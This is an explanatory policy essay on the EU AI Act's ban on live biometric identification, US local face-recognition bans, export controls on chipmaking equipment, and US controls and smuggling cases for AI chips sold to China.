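The European Parliament voted in June 2023 for a full ban on real-time biometric surveillance, but the deal with national governments that December departed from that position, according to Biometric Update's *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU with final green light*. During the talks, members of Parliament had considered accepting limited police use in return for concessions elsewhere, as Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions* reported. The final text, reproduced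 in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, lets police use real-time identification for three purposes:

1. to search for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
2. to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
3. to find or identify a suspect in a listed crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

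The listed crimes range from terrorism and murder to drug trafficking and environmental crime. The drafters started from the 32 offences in an earlier EU law and kept those for which they thought live identification was most likely to be necessary, according to the European Commission's *Recital 33*.

Suppose police want to find a murder suspect in a railway station. Their country must first have passed a law allowing such searches. The police then assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system in an EU database and apply to a judge or an independent authority, whose decision binds them. The request must limit the search to a certain time, place and person. In an urgent case they can start at once and apply within 24 hours. If the judge refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results, according to the official explanatory text reproduced by DATUREX, a German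 data-protection firm. They also cannot base a decision that harms someone legally on a match alone.

The rules are looser for searches of recorded footage, which police may run after a significant delay, subject to separate safeguards. Waiting a few minutes does not turn a live search into a recorded one, but the same equipment may do both, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out. Police can therefore buy the cameras and software lawfully, and inspectors have to find out when and why somebody ran a search.

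### Fines without cases

A company that breaks Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so one with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million. Police forces have no turnover, and each country decides how far to fine its own public bodies. The largest penalties therefore matter least for the ban on live identification, which is aimed at police.

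Authorities have been able to impose the fines since August 2025. A year after the prohibitions took effect, no authority had announced enforcement action under them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Press coverage from December 2026 mentions none either. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the European Commission gained its own powers to investigate prohibited practices only on 2 August 2026.

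Hungary gives reason to doubt that an absence of cases means everyone is obeying. It passed a law allowing face recognition at Pride events, a use that legal experts say the AI Act prohibits. In September 2025, 31 digital-rights groups cited the law when they complained about slow enforcement, according to Biometric Update's *Digital rights groups urge EU to implement AI Act according to schedule*.

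### The bans of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the EU began to apply two more prohibitions, one on AI systems that make intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and one on systems that make child sexual abuse material. They carry the same maximum fines. Earlier that year, users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, had generated thousands of nude images of people, including minors.

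The Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not include the prohibitions. National governments added them to their negotiating position in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and they became law in July. Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026) describes three rules. Companies may not sell a system intended for making such images, and they may not sell one without reasonable measures to prevent them. Deployers, broadly organisations and professionals, may not use any system to make them. The rule requiring preventive measures reaches further than most use bans, because it can require changes to a general image generator before anyone misuses it.

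On the ban's first day, nine of the ten most popular "undressing" websites in the EU were still accessible, according to research cited in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which relays a Politico report. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had yet to appoint regulators under the AI Act, 15 months after the deadline. The Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta that day what they were doing about such apps, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Pressure on app stores and search engines may work better than pursuing each website, since there are far fewer stores and search engines than websites, but it won't remove programs that people have already downloaded.

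### Why use bans pass, and why they loosen

A city council can ban its police from using face recognition without persuading any other government to do the same. The manufacturer loses a customer but keeps its business, and opponents can't easily argue that the country will fall behind its rivals. Supporters can also point to identifiable victims. By May 2024, at least seven innocent Americans had sued over wrongful arrests involving face recognition, and six of them were Black. A ban on developing the technology would threaten every use, including unlocking a phone, so many more companies would have a reason to fight it.

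*Ban or Restrict Local Government Use of Harmful AI Technologies*, from the research group AI Now Institute, lists clear prohibitions for American states to adopt. Nearly all of them ban a particular use, such as emotion detection or predictive policing. Lane (2026), in *Momentum builds to ban Madison Square Garden's 'surveillance empire'*, reports that in August 2026 the mayor's administration and most of the council supported a New York City bill to stop businesses scanning customers' faces. Two months later the council in Bloomington, Indiana, voted unanimously to ban automated number-plate readers, though the state and university police will keep theirs, according to Indiana Public Media's *Bloomington City Council nixes automated license plate readers* (2026).

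Judged by the three probabilities, use bans do well on adoption and worse on enforcement. Lawmakers can also loosen them quickly, because nobody has to rebuild the technology. When Virginia changed its law, police could buy software that companies had kept improving for customers elsewhere.

Police want exceptions because some crimes are serious and some leads are hard to get any other way. The head of a California intelligence centre told MacMillan that if his analysts identified a possible murderer, "we are not going to just sit on it". This is a strong argument for searching after a murder, but a much weaker one for scanning everyone in a street. A sheriff's sergeant in Oregon told the ABA Journal that face recognition was not the "be-all-end-all" of policing.

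Critics think the EU exceptions are too loose, even for serious crimes. Legal scholars writing on Verfassungsblog call the exceptions vague and the safeguards insufficient. Two Belgian rights groups want a complete national ban on real-time use, according to Biometric Update's *EU ban on 'unacceptable' AI comes into force with crucial details unresolved* (2025).

Many of the American bans relied on evidence that the software makes mistakes, especially with Black faces. That argument weakens as the software improves. EFF opposes police use even if the software is 100% accurate, because police could identify everyone at a protest, and on this view better software makes a ban more necessary.

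The ACLU of Louisiana has another objection to letting New Orleans build its own live system, even under strict local rules. Its advocacy director told NPR that no city ordinance could protect people if state or federal officials took over the system.

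## Chipmaking: a ban on machines and on engineers' work

Controls on chipmaking equipment are more ambitious than bans on police use of face recognition, which leave companies free to make and improve the software. They aim to stop China from making the most advanced chips at all. The Netherlands, the United States and Japan block sales to China of a growing list of machines. Since October 2022 the United States has also restricted what its citizens and residents may do for Chinese chip factories, known as fabs. That rule is the closest thing so far to a ban on hardware work.

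### Why one Dutch firm matters

A chip begins as part of a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto the wafer with light, other machines etch the pattern and add new material, and the fab repeats this for dozens of layers. The smallest feature that a lithography machine can print in one exposure is roughly:

smallest feature = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

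The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and k depends on the process and cannot fall below 0.25. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm, or billionths of a metre) and have an aperture of 1.35. If k is 0.3, they can print features of about 43 nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, and with an aperture of 0.33 and the same k they can print features of about 12 nm. Chipmakers name each generation of technology, or node, after a size such as 7 nm or 5 nm, but these names no longer match any single measurement on the chip.

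EUV light is hard to make and steer. The machine fires lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second, producing a plasma at about 200,000°C that gives off the light, according to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025). Air and glass absorb EUV, so the machine has to steer the beam through a near-vacuum with mirrors instead of lenses. The German company Zeiss takes months to make the mirrors.

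Only ASML, in the Dutch town of Veldhoven, sells such machines. It built a working prototype in 2001 but needed billions of euros more before customers were selling chips made with EUV in 2019. Each machine weighs about 180 tons and costs around $250 million. The Korea Herald's *Why China’s EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade* puts ASML's output at about 70 a year and notes that Nikon and Canon, which once dominated lithography, never got EUV to work.

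The rest of the supply chain is nearly as concentrated. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan make much of the other advanced equipment, and only TSMC, Samsung and Intel produce the most advanced processors in volume. This is close to the best case for enforcing a ban, because three governments control most of the necessary machines, and a 180-ton machine can't be sent abroad over the internet the way software can.

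### Three governments, three lists

The United States began pressing the Dutch government in 2018 to block EUV sales to China, and the Dutch have declined to license them since 2019. ASML told Reuters that it has never sold an EUV system to a customer in China.

China could still buy DUV machines and most other equipment until October 2022, when the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The rule restricted finished AI chips and added certain chipmaking machines to the control list. Exporters also needed a licence for any item under US jurisdiction, however ordinary, if they knew it was for a Chinese fab making advanced chips. For processors, "advanced" meant roughly the 14 or 16 nm node and below. BIS would normally refuse the licence, but it promised to consider applications individually if the fab belonged to a company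 from the US or an allied country.

The United States had acted alone, and companies complained to BIS that foreign suppliers would take their business. BIS replied that it hoped the Wassenaar Arrangement would adopt the controls, despite Russia's veto. Japan and the Netherlands instead agreed to write similar rules.

| Date | Government | What it restricted |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Netherlands | EUV machines |
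| October 2022 | United States | Certain machines, supplies to advanced Chinese fabs, work by US persons |
| July 2023 | Japan | 23 types of chipmaking equipment |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | The more advanced DUV machines, with some deliveries allowed until the end of the year |
| October 2023 | United States | More machines, including some older ASML models bound for advanced fabs |
| December 2024 | United States | More tools, and sales to 140 more companies |

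Washington could also put pressure on its allies. US rules usually cover a foreign product only if American parts make up more than a certain share of its value. In October 2023 BIS reduced that share to zero for some lithography machines, which let it claim jurisdiction over machines built in Veldhoven. According to *Slaying Self-Reliance*, an analysis by Rhodium Group, which researches China's economy, the December 2024 rule extended this reach to many more foreign tools but exempted countries with equivalent controls. The Netherlands and Japan could therefore keep control of their own licensing as long as they roughly matched the American list.

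The allied rules had several gaps, including maintenance. A fab's machines need spare parts and visits from the manufacturer's engineers. In April 2024, American officials were still urging the Dutch to stop companies from servicing machines that they had sold to China before the Dutch controls, according to Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024). Rhodium described servicing as a priority in the negotiations that December.

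Another gap was that many restrictions depended on the buyer. A company could sell a machine to a fab making older chips but not to an advanced fab. Some Chinese companies built the two side by side and joined them with a "wafer bridge" so that wafers could pass between them. American toolmakers also set up subsidiaries in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia, run by non-US persons, to keep selling to advanced fabs. The December 2024 rule tried to stop both practices.

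In October 2025 a US House committee reported that the three governments' rules still didn't match. Non-American firms had sold to Chinese companies that American firms were not allowed to supply, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China* (2025). The committee alleged no illegal sales and was objecting to what the rules allowed. *Selling the Forges of the Future* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025) recommended extending the controls to all of China and to components as well as machines.

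### The US-persons rule

Most export controls apply to goods or knowledge. Under these controls, BIS cannot easily stop an American from repairing a Dutch machine in Wuhan if the machine contains nothing that falls under US jurisdiction. The US-persons rule of October 2022 closed this gap by restricting the work of US persons, who include citizens, permanent residents, American companies and anybody physically in the United States.

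Under the rule, a US person needs a licence to do any of the following if it would help a Chinese fab develop or produce advanced chips:

- ship an item to China, or move it within China, even if US export rules don't otherwise cover the item;
- help someone else to do so;
- service such an item.

For the most sensitive machines, the US person needs a licence no matter which fab owns them. BIS presumes refusal here too, with the same exception for fabs owned by American and allied companies.

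BIS relied on a law that lets it restrict Americans' support for nuclear weapons, missiles and other weapons of mass destruction abroad. Such restrictions had generally applied only to people who knew what their work was for. BIS argued that China deliberately mixed its civilian and military industries, so an engineer often couldn't know, and that advanced chips could always end up being used to design weapons. An American therefore needs a licence under this law even to repair a machine for making phone processors. No allied government had placed a similar restriction on its citizens, as a commenter pointed out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023).

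The rule covers certain activities, not employment as such, although news reports often described it as forbidding Americans to work for Chinese chip companies. But its definition of "support" was open-ended, and a manager who approved a delivery might be breaking the law. BIS expected only five extra licence applications a year, presumably because it thought most people would stop the work instead of asking for permission.

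They stopped very quickly. BIS announced the rule on 7 October, and it took effect on 12 October. By then ASML had told its US staff, including foreign nationals living there, not to serve any customer in China until further notice, according to a Bloomberg report carried by TechCentral. BNN Bloomberg (2022) reported a week later that Applied Materials, KLA and Lam had withdrawn employees from China's leading memory chip maker. Fabs run day and night, so eeNews Europe's *Chip war turns to personnel* predicted that losing lithography engineers would reduce output significantly.

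Some of this was temporary caution. Whalen explained in *Western suppliers cut ties with Chinese chipmakers as U.S. curbs bite* that companies commonly suspend all business after new restrictions and resume some of it once their lawyers have read the rules. ASML could also keep shipping older machines from Europe, and it expected the measures to affect only about 5% of its order backlog.

Americans employed by Chinese firms had a harder choice. The Wall Street Journal counted 43 American citizens in senior posts at 16 Chinese chip companies (Jeong, *What about US export controls*). One was Gerald Yin, who had worked in Silicon Valley for two decades before founding the Shanghai toolmaker AMEC in 2004. AMEC announced that its business was normal (South China Morning Post, *China chip tool firm AMEC says its business operating normal*). Some months later, two American citizens left its board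 for "personal reasons" (Zhang, *Tech war*). Two more gave up their positions as "core technical personnel" but stayed at the company (Shen, *China's top chip equipment maker sees two US executives step aside*).

AMEC's annual report disclosed in April 2025 that Yin had given up his US citizenship and become a Chinese citizen again. The company gave no reason, according to zhangxinyue (2025), a writer for the Chinese business site TMTPost. Caixin's *From Silicon Valley to Shanghai* (2026) reports that in January 2026 he planned to sell some of his shares to pay tax connected with the change. Engineers can lawfully avoid the rule by renouncing US citizenship and staying out of the United States, because they are then no longer US persons.

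Most of what is known about compliance comes from company filings like these, not from prosecutions. A new job title doesn't show whether a person's work has changed.

In October 2023 BIS exempted Americans who work for companies headquartered in the United States or a close ally, as long as no Chinese company owns their employer. JD Supra's *Hot Topics in International Trade* also lists an exemption for clerical work. An American at ASML could therefore service a Dutch machine in China again, if Dutch rules allowed it. This was fair to the engineers, but the rule no longer covered many of the people whose departure had caused alarm a year earlier.

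### Buying early

Chinese fabs used the gaps and delays to stock up on equipment. In 2024 they bought $38 billion of it from the five largest foreign suppliers, 66% more than in 2022, according to the House committee's figures, reported in TrendForce's *U.S. Lawmakers Say China Bought Nearly $40B in Chipmaking Gear* (2025). Many of these machines were for ordinary chips, such as those in cars, which the rules mostly don't restrict.

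Rhodium found better evidence of stockpiling in Chinese customs records. Between early 2022 and early 2024, the average price of ASML's non-EUV machines rose by about 20% worldwide, while the average price of lithography systems entering China more than tripled. Inflation can't explain the difference, so Chinese buyers must have switched to more advanced models. They had months of warning from public negotiations over the Dutch and Japanese rules. The trend peaked in the second half of 2023, as those rules were taking effect, and then levelled off.

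### What Chinese fabs can make

SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, had produced a 7 nm processor for a Huawei phone by August 2023 without any EUV machines. The Korea Herald reports that Chinese companies claim to be close to 3 nm, but that most of their advanced production remains at around 7 nm. TSMC and Samsung are moving to 2 nm.

To print features this small with DUV, a fab exposes the same layer several times with slightly shifted patterns. Each extra exposure takes time and may spoil the chip. Suppose a chip has ten critical layers, each of which needs one exposure with EUV or four with DUV, and every exposure ruins 1% of chips. The yield, or share of chips that work, is:

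EUV: 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90%
DUV: 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 67%

The DUV fab also needs four times as many exposures as the EUV fab, so it uses about 5.4 times as many for each working chip. These figures are invented, but they show why a Chinese fab can reach an advanced node and still struggle to make money from it.

Real yields are secret, but in February 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that the yield for Huawei's latest AI chips had reached nearly 40%, up from about 20% a year earlier. If this is right, Chinese fabs were wasting more than half of their best chips but improving fast. In 2022 Martijn Rasser, a security researcher, told Whalen that the US-persons rule would cause "a degradation over time" in China's abilities. The chips SMIC has made since show little sign of that.

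### The Shenzhen prototype

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. The machine filled nearly a whole factory floor and produced EUV light, but it had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Reuters relied on unnamed sources, and neither Huawei, which coordinates the work, nor the Chinese authorities commented.

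Former ASML engineers made the project possible. The laboratory recruited recently retired, Chinese-born specialists and gave some of them identity cards with false names. A national recruitment drive that began in 2019 offered chip experts signing bonuses starting at 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). The US-persons rule doesn't cover most engineers who built their careers in Veldhoven, and ASML told Reuters that it cannot restrict where former employees work. In 2019, ASML won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets, but he declared bankruptcy and kept working in Beijing.

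The laboratory also took parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the real buyer. It used restricted components from Nikon and Canon too. The mirrors are harder to replace, and Reuters' sources said the prototype lags behind ASML's machines mainly because it lacks Zeiss-quality optics.

Later reporting suggests that China is still years away from an EUV machine fit for mass production. In October 2026 a Chinese start-up, Langdao Silex, exhibited an EUV light source with a claimed output of 15 watts, but did not switch it on. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* notes that nobody has verified the figure and that the company expects to need another three to five years to bring the technology to market. ASML has used 250-watt sources in mass production since 2018, according to Soha's Vietnamese news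 report *Trung Quốc công bố "Trái tim" của máy quang khắc EUV*. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV expert at Hanyang University in Seoul, told the Korea Herald that China might manage a one-off demonstration but was unlikely to have a machine for mass production within a decade.

### Years gained or a rival created

Supporters can reasonably claim that the controls delayed China for a long time. SMIC ordered an EUV machine in 2018 and would probably have had it running by about 2020. If China makes its first EUV chips in 2030, the Dutch refusal will have delayed it by roughly ten years. Even people inside the Shenzhen project told Reuters that the restrictions had slowed China for years and limited Huawei's production of advanced chips.

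Critics reply that the controls gave Chinese toolmakers the customers they had lacked. A fab that can buy a proven American machine has little reason to try an unproven Chinese one, but it will try one if it has no choice, and the toolmaker learns from the results. Rhodium concluded that the controls had accelerated China's drive for self-sufficiency. Sales at the country's five largest listed toolmakers grew at an annual rate of at least 30% in each of the nine quarters before Rhodium's analysis. Chinese toolmakers had 21% of their home market in the second quarter of 2025, according to Caixin's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025). The brokerage Bernstein expects their share to reach 52% in 2028.

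ASML's finance chief made a similar argument in October 2026, saying that the MATCH Act, a proposed US law, would push China to build its own tools (The Vanguard USA, *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's*). He may well be right, but ASML also wants to keep selling in China.

The critics' figures don't show how much of the growth the controls caused. China set up a large state fund for its chip industry in 2014, years before the Dutch refusal, and foreign toolmakers' sales in China also rose steeply after 2022. Both sides could be right, since a ban can delay a rival by ten years and still leave it independent afterwards. That outcome might be acceptable to a government that only wants a temporary lead, but much less so to one that hopes to use the same chokepoint again in 2035.

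Comparing types of machine would help to settle the argument. If Chinese toolmakers have gained most where the controls are tightest, and much less where fabs can still buy foreign machines freely, the controls probably drove the growth. If they have gained about equally in both, subsidies and a growing market explain more of it. Researchers would have to account for how hard each type of machine is to copy, because the tightest controls cover the hardest ones. They would also need the Chinese share of equipment on advanced production lines, since the national figure includes many fabs that make simple chips.

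SMIC's yield over the next few years would also be informative, especially if foreign companies stop servicing its DUV machines. A falling yield would mean that the fabs still depend on foreign engineers and spare parts, while a rising one would suggest that they have learned to do without them. SMIC has good reason to keep its yield secret, so outsiders will probably have to estimate it by taking apart Huawei's phones and counting how many the company sells.

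## AI chips: US export controls on China since 2022

The controls on chipmaking machines aim to stop China from making advanced AI chips. A second set of US rules aims to stop it from buying them. Finished chips are much harder to track than 180-ton machines, because Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, sells millions of them, and a van can carry several servers with eight chips each. Chinese companies can also use chips without importing them, by renting time on them in foreign data centres.

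The US government began restricting sales of Nvidia's best chips to China in August 2022, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*. It did not limit how many of these chips American companies could buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security has described its targets as chips "critical for military advantage", but Chinese internet companies want the same chips for chatbots.

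### Chips designed to fit the rule

The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it reached the thresholds for both computing speed and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. The second speed matters because companies train large models on thousands of chips at once.

BIS now calls its measure of calculating speed total processing performance, or TPP. An AI chip spends most of its time multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. The measure counts each of these steps as two operations and gives more credit for longer numbers:

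TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bits per number

Nvidia's H200 can perform 989.5 trillion such steps a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832. It works half as fast on 16-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) lists this figure for both the H200 and the older H100, which differ mainly in their memory.

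The 2022 limits were 4,800 for speed and 600 gigabytes a second for data exchange. Nvidia's A100 reached both, with 4,992 and 600. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. It later made a similar version of the much faster H100, called the H800. Both new chips were legal, which shows how easily engineers can design around a numerical limit, though such limits are also easy for officials to check.

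In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the rule. It dropped the data-exchange limit, so a chip could be controlled for its speed alone, as the A800 and H800 then were. It also began dividing a chip's TPP by its area, because customers could otherwise have bought more small, fast chips instead. The new rule also covered companies headquartered in China, wherever they took delivery. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* cited press reports that officials expected to update the controls at least once a year.

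Nvidia responded with the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 was just under 2,400, one of the new lower limits. The H20 was a poor chip for training large models, but it could read its memory faster than an H100. The rule did not limit memory speed, which often determines how quickly a chip can run a trained model.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | Licence required since 2022 |
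| A800 | 4,992 | Unrestricted until autumn 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | Unrestricted until April 2025, then under licence |
| H200 | 15,832 | Allowed under licence since the policy change of December 2025 |
| B300 | 54,000 | Blocked |

In December 2024 BIS extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor in an AI chip. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the aim as delaying China's advanced AI and impairing its chip industry. Officials usually stressed a narrower aim, keeping chips from the Chinese army.

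### A worldwide rule that nobody enforced

BIS published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI diffusion rule, five days before President Biden left office in January 2025. Smugglers buy chips in countries where sales need no licence, so the rule would have required one almost everywhere, with exceptions for close allies and small orders. One exception would have let a customer buy chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 26.9 million a year, which the White House described as roughly 1,700 advanced chips. The rule would also have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.

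Companies had until mid-May 2025 to prepare. Days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive", according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). Chipmakers and several foreign governments had objected to the rule. It stayed in the regulations until BIS formally withdrew it in November 2026.

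It is therefore impossible to say how well a worldwide licence would have worked, but its withdrawal did have an effect. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* describes a gap during which data centres multiplied in countries such as Singapore, where Chinese companies could rent computing power to train and run models. Companies headquartered in China still needed a licence to buy the chips, even outside China. BIS repeated this in June 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). But a Singaporean company could buy the chips without a licence and take Chinese customers.

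### Sales under licence

The Trump administration treated chip sales partly as something to bargain over. In April 2025 it required a licence for the H20, which stopped sales. By August it had agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue. On 8 December 2025 the president announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and that the government would take 25%. The H200 has 6.7 times the TPP of the H20. Until then, the US had blocked sales of chips of this class to China for a little over three years.

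Under a January 2026 rule, BIS would review export applications individually, instead of presuming refusal, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory below a certain speed. Nvidia's H200 qualifies easily, and AMD's MI325X qualifies narrowly, with a TPP of 20,919. According to the Federal Register (2026), a manufacturer may ship China no more than half as many of a product as it ships to customers for use in the United States. The manufacturer must also show that the sales won't delay American orders, and the buyer must screen its own customers to prevent prohibited users from accessing the chips remotely.

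In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released the licensing records. Reuters reported that officials had approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, and The Korea Times gave the total as about 880,000. Both figures count approvals rather than deliveries, and Beijing has at times told Chinese firms to avoid American chips. The Pentagon has identified some approved buyers as having ties to the Chinese military.

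### How many chips do smugglers move?

Smugglers can get even heavy servers into China by ordering them through a company in a third country and forwarding them from there. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said for years that there was no evidence of chip smuggling to China. He once pointed out that one of the company's newest systems weighs nearly two tons and does not fit in a pocket or a backpack.

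In December 2025 American prosecutors announced that investigators in Texas had broken up a ring dealing in at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. Its members had allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. The president decided to allow sales of the H200 on the same day as the announcement. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro Computer, including a co-founder, over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China.

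Prosecutions reveal only the smuggling that is caught, so researchers have tried to estimate the total. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. It relied on press reports and other public evidence, and the range is wide because much of the trade leaves no public trace. In July 2025 the Financial Times concluded from sales contracts, company filings and interviews that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months.

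If a chip and its share of the server cost roughly $50,000, $1 billion buys about 20,000 chips, or 80,000 a year at that rate. The alleged Super Micro scheme would have involved about 50,000 chips if all $2.5 billion was spent on AI servers. Both estimates are consistent with the think tank's range, and they make its lower end look improbable.

Even so, the government approved far more chips than smugglers probably moved. Its 880,000 approvals over six months were more than six times the median estimate of smuggling for all of 2024. The comparison is imperfect, because companies may not have delivered all the approved chips and smugglers can supply newer models that no licence covers. But better policing, such as more inspectors, would have stopped only the smuggling, because the government had chosen to stop banning the H200.

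Senator Elizabeth Warren made a similar point when Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. She said the main questions were how he had raised profits by endangering national security and "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang would dispute that he had raised profits by endangering national security.

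### Megaspeed

The best-known smuggling allegations concern Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that also operates in Malaysia. It agreed to buy $12 billion of chips from Nvidia, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). American authorities are investigating whether some of the chips went to China. Megaspeed denies smuggling and says its business is lawful.

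The Commerce Department opened an inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records. In 2025 American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed's premises and questioned its chief executive at the time, Alice Huang, who is not related to Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Singapore did not find enough evidence to charge her, but barred her from returning. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, and the US Justice Department took over the inquiry, which had become a criminal investigation. Singapore is separately investigating alleged false declarations about server purchases. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the chips passed through the country only on paper.

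In November 2026 news organisations reported that Jensen Huang had had an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, whom US officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. He has said he did not believe she was a spy. It is not known whether she influenced his lobbying for looser controls. He resigned on 12 November, and the board reinstated him 11 days later, after President Trump spoke up for him. The same week, the government put Megaspeed and its Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries on a trade blacklist.

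On 1 December, Huang answered questions from House committee leaders behind closed doors for nearly 12 hours. The Irish Times' *Jensen Huang admits Nvidia chips were smuggled into China* (2026) cited several lawmakers in the room as saying that he had conceded for the first time that Nvidia chips were smuggled into China. WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026), however, quoted Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the foreign affairs committee, as saying that Huang had accepted that some American AI chips were diverted but had not specifically said they were Nvidia's. The committees have promised a transcript, which should settle the matter. In his opening remarks, Huang said that to the best of his knowledge Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China.

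At the time, a company like Megaspeed did not need a licence to buy chips for a data centre in Malaysia, but sending them on to China without one would have been a crime. The industry generally believed that keeping the chips in Malaysia and renting them to a Chinese company was legal, and such rentals had become a very large business. Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of the data centre capacity in Johor, the Malaysian state across the water from Singapore, according to S&P Global figures in The Korea Times.

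### The rule of November 2026

The government moved against this business a few days after Huang resigned. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, so it applied while the public could still comment. It refers to AI as "Super Intelligence", following an executive order of that September, but it covers ordinary AI chips. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, which is unusual for a Commerce Department regulation.

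To curb smuggling, the rules now require exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient's parent company is American and the exporter files reports. The rules also restore older requirements for other countries, including the United Arab Emirates, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* reported that Nvidia had stopped shipping to the four Southeast Asian countries.

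Another part covers renting computing power anywhere outside the United States. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre gives, or will give, companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country access to more than 12 million TPP. That is about 758 H200s at 15,832 TPP each, or less than 8% of the capacity of a data centre with 10,000 of them. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt.

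The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, the model that made it well known. It used H800s, which have the same TPP as H200s. At that rate, 758 chips would take about five months, so a tenant below the limit could still train something like V3 but would struggle to train a much larger model. The tenant could also rent from several data centres, so the rule adds up the capacity of "linked" sites, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as sites that share work and data as one. Unlinked sites each have their own limit, but training one large model across them is hard without linking them.

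BIS cannot monitor how every rented chip is used, so it has made sellers responsible for checking. Nvidia is expected to obtain a data centre's checks on its own customers, including who owns them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use until the seller resolves the doubt. The rule also applies after delivery. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre needs permission to switch chips it already owns to serving Chinese tenants above the limit. Data centres already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

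A third part concerns chips that Chinese companies design and have made abroad. In 2024 researchers took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a chip made by TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer that was not allowed to supply Huawei. The new rule gives factories fewer ways to treat such a chip as uncontrolled, and it also affects designers in some friendly countries, including Israel.

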